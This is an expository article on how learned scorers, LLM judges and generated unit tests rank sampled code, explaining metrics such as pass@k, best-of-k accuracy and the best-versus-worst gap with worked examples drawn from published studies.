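# Testing whether learned scorers can rank sampled code: best-versus-worst gaps and failures of the top-scored program

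## Sampling many programs and choosing one

A large language model, a system trained to continue text, can write a hundred different programs from the same description in ordinary English. On a hard problem, a few of them may work while the rest crash or give wrong answers, so users need a way to choose. They can run every program against tests, or they can use a scorer, which is any system that gives each program a number meant to rise with its chance of being correct. Learned scorers are usually language models themselves, and they read the code without running it. Researchers check such a scorer by running the programs and measuring how well its ranking agrees with the results.

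A model receives a problem and generates a number of candidate programs, called the candidate pool. The scorer rates each candidate, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A researcher then runs that candidate against a set of unit tests, called the reference tests, and counts it as correct if it passes them all. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) split the success of this procedure into coverage, the share of problems for which the pool holds at least one correct candidate, and precision, how often that candidate can be picked out. Coverage rises as the model generates more samples, while precision depends on the scorer.

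### Why the samples differ

A language model writes one token, a word or a fragment of one, at a time. At each step it computes a number $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities and draws a token at random:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. Suppose one token has a raw score 1 higher than another's. At a temperature of 0.8, the first token is about 3.5 times as likely as the second, and at 0.2 it is about 148 times as likely. Low temperatures therefore give nearly the same program every time. Higher temperatures give more varied programs, and since each token depends on those before it, one unusual choice early in the program can lead to a different algorithm.

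The best temperature depends on how many programs the user can sample. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. For one small version of Codex, a temperature of 0.2 was best with a single sample and 0.8 was best with a hundred. High temperatures make the average program worse but the samples more varied, which helps if somebody can recognise the good one.

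### What a unit test checks

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, one beginner's exercise is to write a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, and one of its tests checks that "hello" and "l" give "heo". In programming contests, the test feeds text to the program and compares what it prints with the expected output, usually under a time limit. Both kinds of test check only the program's behavior, so two programs that share almost no code can both pass, while one that differs from a correct program by a single character can fail.

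Four collections of problems with tests recur in the research:

- HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues wrote by hand because solutions to many published problems were already on the web, has 164 short Python functions with an average of 7.7 tests each.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, has 974 entry-level Python tasks with three tests each.
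- CodeContests, from Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, has 13,328 training, 117 validation and 165 test problems from programming competitions, with some 200 tests for each problem in the test set.
- LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, held 511 contest problems by May 2024, each with its release date, so that researchers can test a model only on problems newer than its training data; the latest release, according to systems-analysis.ru, has 1,055.

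These collections are becoming easy for current models. Vals AI, which ranks models on public benchmarks, now lists LiveCodeBench as archived, and the model in 92nd place on its table solves 69.86% of the problems. When a model solves nearly every problem on the first try, a scorer can add little by choosing among its samples. Recent work makes more use of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks in which a model must fix a reported issue in a real software project. Each candidate is the finished patch from one complete attempt by a coding agent, and an attempt often takes dozens of steps.

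### Why use a scorer when tests exist

Often there are no tests. Chen and colleagues gave the example of autocomplete, where a programmer has typed half a function and wants one suggestion, but nobody has written tests for the unfinished code. In 2022 Inala, Wang and colleagues, in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, added that code under development often cannot run at all, because other parts of the project are missing or its dependencies are not installed. Tests that do exist may also be poor. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, say that tests taken from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes have nothing to do with the issue.

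Running sampled programs is also a safety risk, because a generated program can delete files or send data over the network, and nobody knows what it does before it runs. Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, an isolated environment, to contain theirs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short routine for running candidates against tests, with a warning in the code that a production system also needs resource limits, network isolation and a security review.

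Speed is the best-documented reason to use a learned scorer instead of running tests. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) timed both methods on CodeContests, using hardware of roughly equal rental price. Running the full tests processed 2.95 programs a second, while a scorer with 1.5 billion parameters processed 22.53. The difference is similar when a model has to write the tests first. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, excluding the time to write the candidates, writing and running eight tests took 3.20 seconds per problem and scoring took 0.31 seconds. Writing the tests took about two thirds of the 3.20 seconds.

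Although faster, a scorer can be much less accurate than the full tests. With 64 candidates per problem, the scorer that Orlanski and colleagues timed put a correct program first on 6.34% of the CodeContests problems, while selection by the full tests reached 20.69%. Running only the first ten tests and scoring the candidates that passed reached 18.06%, and was faster than scoring every candidate because so few passed. Using a scorer alone therefore makes the most sense when even a handful of tests would be slow or impossible to run.

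### pass@k and best-of-k accuracy

Two quantities describe what a pool offers and what a scorer gets out of it. The first is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled candidates is correct. Drawing $k$ samples once and looking gives a noisy answer, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

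averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ that contain no correct candidate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the case of 200 samples of which 50 pass. Then pass@1 is 0.25, and the formula gives a pass@10 of 0.948. The tempting shortcut $1-(1-0.25)^{10}$ gives 0.944, which is close here, but Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased.

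Best-of-k accuracy is the chance that the top-scored of $k$ sampled candidates is correct. Orlanski and colleagues compute it from a ranking of all $n$ candidates by score. Number the ranks from 1 at the top, and let $y_r$ be 1 if the candidate at rank $r$ is correct and 0 if it is not. Then

$$\text{best-of-}k = \sum_{r=1}^{n-k+1} y_r\,\frac{\binom{n-r}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ candidates in which the candidate at rank $r$ ranks highest, which requires the other $k-1$ members to come from the $n-r$ candidates below it.

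A pool of four programs with only one correct shows how pass@2 relates to best-of-2 accuracy. Three of the six possible pairs include the correct program, so pass@2 is one half. If the scorer ranks that program first, it picks it in all three pairs, and best-of-2 accuracy is also one half. If the scorer ranks it second, it picks it in two pairs, and accuracy falls to a third. If the scorer ranks it last, accuracy is zero, which is worse than a random pick, which is right a quarter of the time. In general, pass@k is the upper limit on best-of-k accuracy and pass@1 is the accuracy of a random choice, and a scorer is supposed to raise accuracy from pass@1 to pass@k.

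The gap between pass@1 and pass@100 was very large for early models. Inala and colleagues sampled 100 programs per problem from Codex and ranked them with a small trained scorer. They used HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, whose test set has 5,000 contest and interview problems. The last column below shows the scorer's gain over a random pick as a fraction of the gap between pass@1 and pass@100.

| Problems | Temperature | pass@1 | Top-scored of 100 | pass@100 | Distance closed |
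|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 0.8 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 24.1% | 3% |
| HumanEval | 0.8 | 26.3% | 32.3% | 88.4% | 10% |
| HumanEval | 0.2 | 35.2% | 42.7% | 69.5% | 22% |
| MBPP | 0.8 | 36.4% | 41.8% | 84.8% | 11% |
| MBPP | 0.2 | 47.2% | 46.8% | 70.0% | −2% |

On HumanEval, the pool contained a correct program for nearly nine in ten problems, but the scorer chose one for about a third. Lowering the temperature reduced the share of problems with a correct program in the pool, but the user still got better programs because the average candidate had improved. On MBPP at low temperature, the scorer did slightly worse than a random pick. Inala and colleagues attribute this to the smaller gap between pass@1 and pass@100, but a gap of 22.8 points still leaves a lot of room to beat a random pick.

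These figures are for a model from 2021, and a single attempt now succeeds far more often. The gap between one attempt and the best of several has narrowed but remains. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) ran MiniMax-M2.7 on SWE-bench Verified. One attempt solved 75.47% of the tasks, and at least one of three attempts succeeded on 82.20%. When the same model judged its own three attempts and picked one, it solved 75.85%, a gain well within the run-to-run variation, at 3.5 times the cost. The same procedure helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash more, raising its success rate from 72.60% to 74.30%, while at least one attempt succeeded on 80.60%. Scorers trained to choose among attempts, and given more of them, have produced larger gains. Shum and colleagues picked among 32 attempts and raised the success rate of one Qwen model from 51.6% to 62.0% and of a stronger one from 67.0% to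 74.6%.

### Wrong scores and wrong tests

A scorer can also filter candidates by accepting every program that scores above a threshold and rejecting the rest. Each decision then has one of four outcomes, since the program may be correct or incorrect and the scorer may accept or reject it.

| | Candidate is correct | Candidate is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer accepts | true positive | false positive |
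| Scorer rejects | false negative | true negative |

When only one program is returned, scoring an incorrect program too high can do more harm than scoring a correct one too low. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates are correct. A scorer could reject 29 of those 30 and still return a correct program, provided it ranked the remaining one first. But if it gives a single incorrect program the highest score, it returns that program, however well it scored the other 99. A selection error occurs when the scorer ranks an incorrect program first even though the pool contains a correct one.

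All of this assumes that the tests correctly identify which candidates are correct, and sometimes they don't. One MBPP exercise asks for a program that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Austin and colleagues found that every solution they sampled from their best model deleted all occurrences. These wrong programs all passed because no test used a string with more than two occurrences of the character. This is a test false pass, an incorrect candidate that the reference tests accept, which differs from a scorer's false positive. If a scorer correctly gives the delete-everything program a low score, the tally records a false negative, while a high score is recorded as a true positive. An over-specific test can also reject a working program, so that a scorer that ranked it first is wrongly marked as having failed. Better tests would correct the tally in both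 cases without changing the scorer's ranking.

Two checks compare a scorer's ranking with the results of the reference tests. The best-worst gap is the pass rate of the top-scored candidates minus that of the bottom-scored candidates, taking one of each per problem. Random scores would give a gap of about zero. The top-scored failure rate is the share of problems on which the top-scored candidate fails, which is what a user would notice. On HumanEval at the higher temperature, the scorer of Inala and colleagues had a top-scored failure rate of 67.7%. For 11.6% of the problems, the pool held no correct program, so no scorer could have helped. The remaining failures, on 56.1% of the problems, were selection errors.

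Neither the best-versus-worst gap nor the failure rate of the top-scored program can substitute for the other. If the top-scored candidates pass on 10% of a set of hard problems and the bottom-scored candidates pass on none, the gap is ten points and the user gets broken code 90% of the time. If the pass rates on easy problems are 95% and 85%, the gap is again ten points, but the user gets broken code 5% of the time.

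## How a scorer learns to rate a program

Two scorers can rank programs in the same order but give scores that mean different things. An 8 from one scorer may be the number of tests a program passed, while an 8 from another means only that the program ranks above one with a 5. The meaning depends on the scorer's input and what its training rewarded.

### Outcome reward models

An outcome reward model is a language model that outputs one number for a finished answer instead of more text. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built theirs in *ACECODER* from a model that could already write code. It reads a problem and one candidate program, and an extra layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the model's internal values at the last token, using learned weights.

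Nobody can say what score a given program deserves, so training relies on comparisons. The developers sample many programs for a problem, run them against tests, and pair a correct program with an incorrect one. Let $r^+$ be the score of the correct program and $r^-$ that of the incorrect one. The Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking, converts the difference into a probability that the correct program is the better of the two:

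$$P = \sigma(r^+ - r^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)}}$$

Training then minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, averaged over all pairs. Here is the loss for one pair under four different sets of scores:

| Correct program | Incorrect program | Probability | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
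| 102 | 101 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |

The slope of the loss sets how strongly a training step pushes the two scores apart. It is large when the scorer has the pair in the wrong order and almost zero once the correct program leads by four points. The scorer therefore learns mostly from pairs it gets wrong or barely gets right.

In the last row both scores are 100 higher than in the first, and the loss is the same. Both programs in a pair answer the same problem, so the loss constrains only the score differences within a problem. A scorer could add 100 to the score of every program for one problem and nothing for the next without changing the loss. A raw score is therefore not a probability, and a score of 4 might belong to the best program in one pool and the worst in another.

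In practice one network scores every problem, so its scores are somewhat related across problems. CodeScaler, the scorer that Zhu and colleagues trained, gave correct programs an average raw score of 10.94 and incorrect ones 3.77. But these averages mix differences within problems with differences between them. Easy problems have more correct programs, so a scorer that gave higher scores to everything written for an easy problem would also produce widely separated averages, even if it could not tell two candidates for the same problem apart. The best-worst gap and the top-scored failure rate use only the order within each pool, so raising every score in a pool by the same amount does not change them. It can change which programs pass a filter that accepts everything above one fixed score.

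### Which programs count as correct

The loss requires a label for which program in each pair is better, and the two best-documented code reward models use different rules to assign that label.

Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 124,000 existing exercises and write about 20 tests for each. Many of these tests were wrong, so the researchers had a stronger code model write one solution per problem and removed every test that this solution failed. They also dropped problems with fewer than five remaining tests, which gave them 87,149 problems with about 16 tests each. The filter relied on one solution per problem, so when that solution had a bug, the filter removed the correct tests that exposed the bug and kept any wrong tests that the solution passed.

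They then sampled 16 programs per problem and measured the share of tests each passed. Two programs formed a training pair if the better one passed more than 80% of the tests, the worse one passed at least one test, and their pass rates differed by more than 40 percentage points. They left out programs that passed no tests because many failed for trivial reasons, such as a missing package. This produced about 300,000 pairs.

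With 20 tests, a program that passes 17 beats one that passes 8, although both are incorrect. A program that passes all 20 forms no pair with one that passes 13, because the difference is only 35 percentage points. A program that passes at least 60% of the tests can never be the loser, so the scorer never trains on a nearly correct program as an example of a bad one. Yet a pool from a good model may contain many nearly correct programs.

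Zhu and colleagues instead counted a program as correct only if it passed every test, so a program that passes all 20 tests can be paired with one that passes 19. They started from 24,000 contest problems whose official solutions pass all their tests. They took candidate programs from a model during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the rewarded attempts become more likely. As the model improved, its programs covered a wide range of quality. They discarded programs from the first 100 of 250 training steps and kept 52,574 pairs. They also added pairs in which the losing program solved a different problem, so that the scorer would not reward good code for the wrong task.

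To compare the two rules, Zhu and colleagues trained a second version of CodeScaler that counted any program with a pass rate above 70% as correct. Each version then chose among eight candidates on four collections of problems. The strict version averaged 42.88% and the looser one 42.41%. The strict version was ahead on all four collections, but by less than a point on each and by only 0.05 points on one. This is weak evidence for the strict rule. Elsewhere, the paper reports a best-of-8 average of 44.15% for the 8-billion-parameter CodeScaler, and the difference between that figure and 42.88% is more than twice the gap between the two versions. The experiment also used a threshold of 70%, whereas Zeng and colleagues used 80%.

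The arguments for labeling a program correct only if it passes every test are stronger than the numbers. Zhu and colleagues point out that a program with a high pass rate may still contain a bug, so calling it correct adds noise to the labels. Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, add that a pass rate partly measures the test suite. For example, a program that fails only on empty input has a pass rate of 95% if one test in 20 uses empty input, but 70% if six do.

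But the strict rule depends on good tests. If one of 16 generated tests expects the wrong answer, every correct program fails it, and the strict rule labels all of them incorrect. A threshold of 80% still counts them as correct. The looser rule therefore makes more sense for the generated tests of Zeng and colleagues than for contest problems with checked tests. The CodeScaler experiment covered only contest problems with checked tests.

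Anyone can download and run both scorers. AceCodeRM, by Zeng and colleagues, comes with 7 or 32 billion parameters, and CodeScaler with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion. General-purpose reward models, such as Skywork-Reward-V2, can score code too. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 41.17% when choosing among eight candidates, slightly more than the smaller AceCodeRM (40.48%) and the two smaller CodeScalers (38.16% and 39.82%). The largest CodeScaler was trained from that Skywork model, so the extra training on code added about three points, or under two by the figure from the labelling experiment.

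Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *KEEP THE LINEAGES ALIVE*, needed a scorer that could rate partial programs so that their software could drop unpromising ones early. They surveyed the open code reward models available in September 2026 and found that most were outcome models, which score only finished programs. Two models scored individual steps, but neither met their needs, so they used the 7-billion-parameter AceCodeRM to rank finished programs and used no reward model for partial ones.

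### Classifiers that predict how a program fails

A scorer can also learn from single programs instead of pairs. In 2022 Inala and colleagues ran 100 programs for each training problem and recorded how each one ended. The simplest version of their scorer learned two labels, correct and wrong. Their "fault-aware" versions separated programs that crash or time out from those that finish with the wrong answer. The most detailed versions distinguished ten kinds of execution error, such as an undefined variable, or nine kinds of wrong output, such as a list of the wrong length.

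The scorer was CodeBERT, a model with 125 million parameters that could read only 512 tokens of problem and program together. It gave each label a probability, and the probability of "correct" served as the score. The version with two labels, correct and wrong, did clearly worse than the fault-aware versions, which also predicted the kind of failure, especially on programs from small models. For the two larger generators, the best version had three labels: correct, wrong answer and execution error. There were between 5 and 40 wrong programs for every correct one, and Inala and colleagues suggest that the harder task of predicting the kind of failure kept the scorer from overfitting to the imbalanced data.

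These scorers learned to avoid crashes better than they learned to pick correct programs. On MBPP, a random program from Codex ran without an error 74.8% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the top-scored one. That is a gain of 18.4 points, while the share of correct programs rose by only 5.4 points. On the APPS test set, the share that ran without an error rose from 59.6% to 73.4%, but the share that was correct rose by less than a point. An undefined variable is visible in a program's text, but spotting a wrong answer requires working out what the program computes.

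Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a classifier's output is meant to be a probability and has the same scale for every problem. But an output of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance that the program is correct. Inala and colleagues gave the rare labels extra weight in training, which tends to push the predicted probability of "correct" above its true frequency.

They also found that a scorer worked best on programs from the model that had supplied its training data, and worst on programs from a model of very different size. Mixing data from all four of their generators gave the best results overall. Zeng and colleagues avoided this mismatch in training by sampling programs from the same model they turned into the scorer, but the mismatch returns when a user applies that scorer to programs from a newer generator.

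### LLM judges and trained selectors

An LLM judge is a language model that reads candidates and grades or compares them, following instructions in a prompt. It needs no extra training, so it is the easiest scorer to set up. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), the judge reads a problem, a response and a reference answer, and outputs 0 or 1. The strong judge has 72 billion parameters and the weak one has 7 billion. The researchers chose a weak judge from the same model family as the generator to check whether it rated answers like its own more highly. The judges in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) also read the question, a reference and the full answer without running anything. A parser separately checks whether the code is valid Python, and a third check runs the tests.

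A judge with a reference answer has an easier task than a scorer choosing among candidates for an unsolved problem. Verdicts of 0 or 1 also make a poor ranking. If a judge accepts 12 of 32 candidates, those 12 tie for first and the other 20 tie for last. The ties then have to be broken at random, so part of any measured gap will depend on luck.

A model that compares the candidates side by side can avoid ties. In generative selection, the model is given the problem and a numbered list of candidates, writes out its reasoning and ends with the number of the candidate it judges best. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to do this by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for picking a correct candidate. Each list had up to 16 candidates, of which at least one and at most half were correct.

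They tested it on LiveCodeBench with eight candidates per problem. When the candidates came from Qwen3-1.7B, a random pick was correct 33.45% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 45.59%. As the selector, Qwen3-1.7B chose a correct program 34.72% of the time before training and 36.84% after. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters reached 41.24%. When the candidates came from that larger model, the small trained selector raised accuracy only from 55.78% to 56.51%, a gain about the size of the variation between runs.

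The same training helped much more on mathematics. Toshniwal and colleagues say this is because unit tests are a less reliable guide to correctness than checking a mathematical answer, and because comparing programs requires attention to edge cases and running time as well as the algorithm. Their selector trained only on mathematics did about as well on code as their selector trained on code (36.45% against 36.84%), and slightly better when the candidates came from a 4-billion-parameter model. Much of what the small model learned may therefore have been how to compare answers in general.

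Generative selection picks only the best candidate, so a researcher can measure how often that candidate fails but has no bottom-scored candidate from which to calculate a best-worst gap. Jiao and colleagues trained models to rank all the candidates in a group of four. They kept only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect program, and the reward was the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the model ranked the correct program higher.

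This reward measures the whole order, but a user mainly cares whether the top-ranked program works. If a group has three correct programs and one incorrect one, and the model ranks the incorrect one second, only one of the three pairs is in the right order. The reward is 1/3, although the user gets a working program. If a group has one correct program and three incorrect ones, and the model ranks the correct one second, two of the three pairs are in the right order. The reward is 2/3, but the user gets a broken program. More than half of the groups that Jiao and colleagues kept had three correct programs.

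The training still improved the choice of the top program. On recent LiveCodeBench problems, a single attempt by Qwen3-30B-Thinking succeeded 65.4% of the time. Having the untrained model choose among four attempts raised this to 68.7%, and having the trained model choose raised it to 70.4%. The trained model also became better at writing programs, although Jiao and colleagues never rewarded it for that. When it both wrote and ranked the candidates, accuracy reached 72.6%.

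### Scores from generated tests

The main alternative to these methods is to run the code. A model writes tests for the problem, and each candidate's score is the number of tests it passes. However, generated tests are often wrong, unlike carefully checked reference tests.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, trained a model called CodeRM-8B to write better unit tests. A larger model first wrote tests for problems with known solutions. If the known solution failed a test, the larger model used the error message to repair the test. The researchers then removed tests that let incorrect programs pass and trained CodeRM-8B to imitate the rest. For programs by Llama3-8B on HumanEval Plus, a version of HumanEval with more tests, a random pick was correct 53.58% of the time. Picking with a general-purpose reward model raised this to 62.20%,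 and picking with CodeRM-8B's tests raised it to 72.01%. On the similarly extended version of MBPP, the reward model did slightly worse than a random pick (48.40% against 49.20%), while CodeRM-8B reached 66.71%. Using more tests helped most on hard problems.

Counting passed tests gives every test an equal vote, including the wrong ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, weight the tests instead, without knowing which programs or tests are correct. They set one test aside and rank the candidates by how many of the other tests they pass. Then they check whether the candidates that pass the held-out test also rank high. The measure of agreement, $\text{AUC}_j$, is the chance that a random candidate that passes test $j$ ranks above a random candidate that fails it, with ties counting as half. If $p_j$ is the share of candidates that pass the test, its weight is

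$$w_j = \max\left(0,\ \text{AUC}_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\, p_j(1-p_j)$$

Suppose the other tests rank four programs A, B, C, D from best to worst. If only A and B pass the held-out test, its results match this ranking perfectly, so $\text{AUC}_j$ is 1 and the weight is 0.125. If only C and D pass, $\text{AUC}_j$ is 0, and the test gets zero weight because it is probably misleading. If only A and D pass, $\text{AUC}_j$ is 0.5 and the weight is also zero. A test that every program passes cannot help rank them, so Sun and colleagues remove it beforehand. They also built a second version that repeatedly recalculates the ranking and the weights together.

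They tried both on about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. CodeT, an earlier method, groups the candidates that pass the same tests and scores each group as a whole.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval Plus | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 68.38% | 58.75% | 66.80% |
| CodeT | 78.05% | 67.87% | 71.90% |
| Equal votes | 80.49% | 69.51% | 68.62% |
| ACES, formula above | 82.93% | 71.34% | 71.19% |
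| ACES, repeated updates | 84.15% | 74.39% | 72.37% |

Most of the gain on HumanEval comes from running the tests at all. The better version of ACES scores 3.66 points higher than equal votes, a difference of six problems out of 164.

The formula works only if the tests are useful on average. For 500 tests, the theory requires correct programs to pass the average test about 7.5 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. If most of the tests share one misreading of the problem, the few good tests will disagree with the majority and lose their weight. A shared misreading also breaks the theory's assumption that test results are independent given whether a program is correct. On the 52 MBPP problems where the average test was unhelpful or misleading, the formula picked a correct program 9 times, and the version with repeated updates did so 16 times.

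Another way to avoid wrong tests is to do without expected outputs. For contest problems, working out the right output can be as hard as solving the problem, but if each input has only one correct output, two programs that print different outputs for the same input cannot both be right. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a model to find inputs on which two candidate programs differ. The model reads the problem and both candidates, runs code to see how they behave, and writes a small program that produces an input. In training, the reward was 1 if the candidates gave different outputs, 0 if they gave the same output and −1 if the input broke the problem's rules.

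To choose among many candidates, the software runs all of them on all of the inputs. For each input it groups the candidates by output, and those in the largest group get one vote. The candidate with the most votes wins. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, with 64 candidates from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the results were:

| Method | Correct program chosen |
|---|---|
| Random pick | 62.8% |
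| General-purpose reward model | 61.9% |
| Tests by the CodeRM method | 68.4% |
| Voting on random inputs | 70.2% |
| Voting on inputs from the trained verifier | 74.5% |

The reward model in this comparison was a general-purpose Skywork model, and CodeScaler was not among the methods, so the table does not show how well the best learned scorers can do. The verifier also takes a lot of computation. With 512 inputs and 64 candidates, it needs 32,768 program runs per problem, in addition to the work of finding the inputs. The vote favors the largest group of candidates that agree, so if most candidates make the same mistake, the correct program will lose the vote on an input that exposes it.

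## Measuring the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored program

Reward models, LLM judges and generated tests all put the candidates for a problem in some order, and the best-worst gap is a quick check of that order. For each problem, the researcher runs the top-scored and the bottom-scored candidate against the reference tests and records 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If $t_i$ is the result of the top-scored candidate for problem $i$ and $b_i$ is that of the bottom-scored one, then over $M$ problems

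$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(t_i - b_i)$$

A problem adds 1 to the sum if only its top-scored candidate passes and subtracts 1 if only its bottom-scored candidate passes. If both pass or both fail, it adds nothing. A negative gap means the scorer tends to rank incorrect programs above correct ones.

The scores serve only to pick the two programs. Computing the difference between the two scores requires no tests, but it doesn't measure correctness, because the top-scored program has the higher score by definition, even if the scores are random. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) rescales the output of reward models using the highest and lowest score for each problem. If the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0, the difference is exactly 1 on every problem for every scorer.

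Large differences in raw scores can mislead too. Shum and colleagues found that one of their early scorers often gave inflated scores to failed attempts and low ones to successful attempts. The best-worst gap uses only the order of scores within each pool, so it also works when the scores are not true probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates confidence scores by their order for the same reason.

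### Five problems worked through

Suppose a scorer ranks four candidates for each of five problems. The second column lists their test results in order from the highest-scored candidate to the lowest-scored.

| Problem | Results | Top-scored | Bottom-scored | Random pick | Perfect pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
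| D | 0 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| E | 1 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | | 60% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The top-scored program passes 60% of the time and the bottom-scored program 20%, a gap of 40 points. A random pick passes 50% of the time, so choosing the top-scored program raises the pass rate by only 10 points. The other 30 points come from the scorer's ability to recognise bad code. That ability is useful for discarding programs, but it doesn't help someone who receives only the top-scored one.

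A perfect picker would gain 30 points over a random pick, so this scorer's highest-scored programs achieve a third of the possible gain. Its choice of lowest-scored program could not be better, because it ranked an incorrect program last on every problem that had one. Readers can't see this imbalance from the gap alone, but they can if the report also gives the pass rate of a random pick.

### Estimating the gap for smaller groups

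Researchers often sample more programs than a user would, then estimate what would happen with a smaller group. They used to draw $k$ candidates at random, take the top-scored one, and repeat this several times. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, point out that this is expensive and gives noisy results. They proposed the best-of-k formula that Orlanski and colleagues later used, which covers every possible group at once. Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, give the same formula under the name rank-score@k.The same counting gives the pass rate of the lowest-scored candidate of $k$. As before, $n$ is the number of candidates, rank 1 is the top, and $y_r$ is 1 if the candidate at rank $r$ is correct. The candidate at rank $r$ is the lowest in its group only if the other $k-1$ members all rank above it. There are $r-1$ candidates above it, so this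 happens in $\binom{r-1}{k-1}$ of the $\binom{n}{k}$ possible groups, and it cannot happen at all if $r$ is less than $k$. Therefore

$$\text{worst-of-}k = \sum_{r=k}^{n} y_r\,\frac{\binom{r-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Turning the ranking upside down and applying the best-of-k formula gives the same answer, which is a handy way to test the code. For problem E, with results 1 0 1 0, the four ranks have weights of 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0 in best-of-2. The correct programs are at ranks 1 and 3, so best-of-2 is 4/6. Reversing the weights gives a worst-of-2 of 2/6. Averaged over all five problems, the results are:

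| Group size $k$ | Best-of-k | Worst-of-k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 4 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

The gap between the highest- and lowest-scored programs doubles when the group size rises from two to four, but only because the lowest-scored program is worse, not because the highest-scored one is better. A published gap is therefore hard to interpret without the group size.

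When $k$ equals $n$, the formula has only one group to average over. Hosseini and colleagues sampled 128 candidates per problem to estimate best-of-64, and Hassid and colleagues also limited $k$ to half of $n$ when they estimated pass@k.

### The highest possible gap

If every program in a pool passes or every program fails, the highest- and lowest-scored programs have the same result, whatever the scorer. Only mixed problems, whose pools hold both correct and incorrect programs, can contribute to the gap, and each adds at most 1 to the sum. The gap therefore cannot exceed the share of problems that are mixed. In the example, A, D and E are mixed, so the largest possible gap is 60 percentage points, and the scorer's gap was 40.

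The ceiling depends on the generator. Suppose each of $N$ samples passes independently with probability $p$. All of them pass with probability $p^N$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the pool is mixed with probability

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to reinforcement learning, where a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. They prove that the chance of a mixed group is highest at $p = 0.5$ and rises with every extra sample. The last two columns below split the ceiling for eight samples into the most that a scorer's top pick could gain over a random pick and the most that its bottom pick could fall below a random pick.

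| Pass chance $p$ | Ceiling, $N=4$ | Ceiling, $N=8$ | Ceiling, $N=16$ | Top part, $N=8$ | Bottom part, $N=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 28.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 68.0% | 90.0% | 99.0% | 65.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.50 | 87.5% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| 0.75 | 68.0% | 90.0% | 99.0% | 25.0 | 65.0 |
| 0.95 | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 5.0 | 28.7 |

With eight samples, the largest possible gap is 99 points for a generator that is right half the time and 34 points for one that is right 95% of the time. For the stronger generator, at most 5 of those 34 points can come from choosing a better program, and the rest can only come from ranking an occasional bad one last. As generators improve, the gap therefore increasingly measures how well the scorer spots failures.

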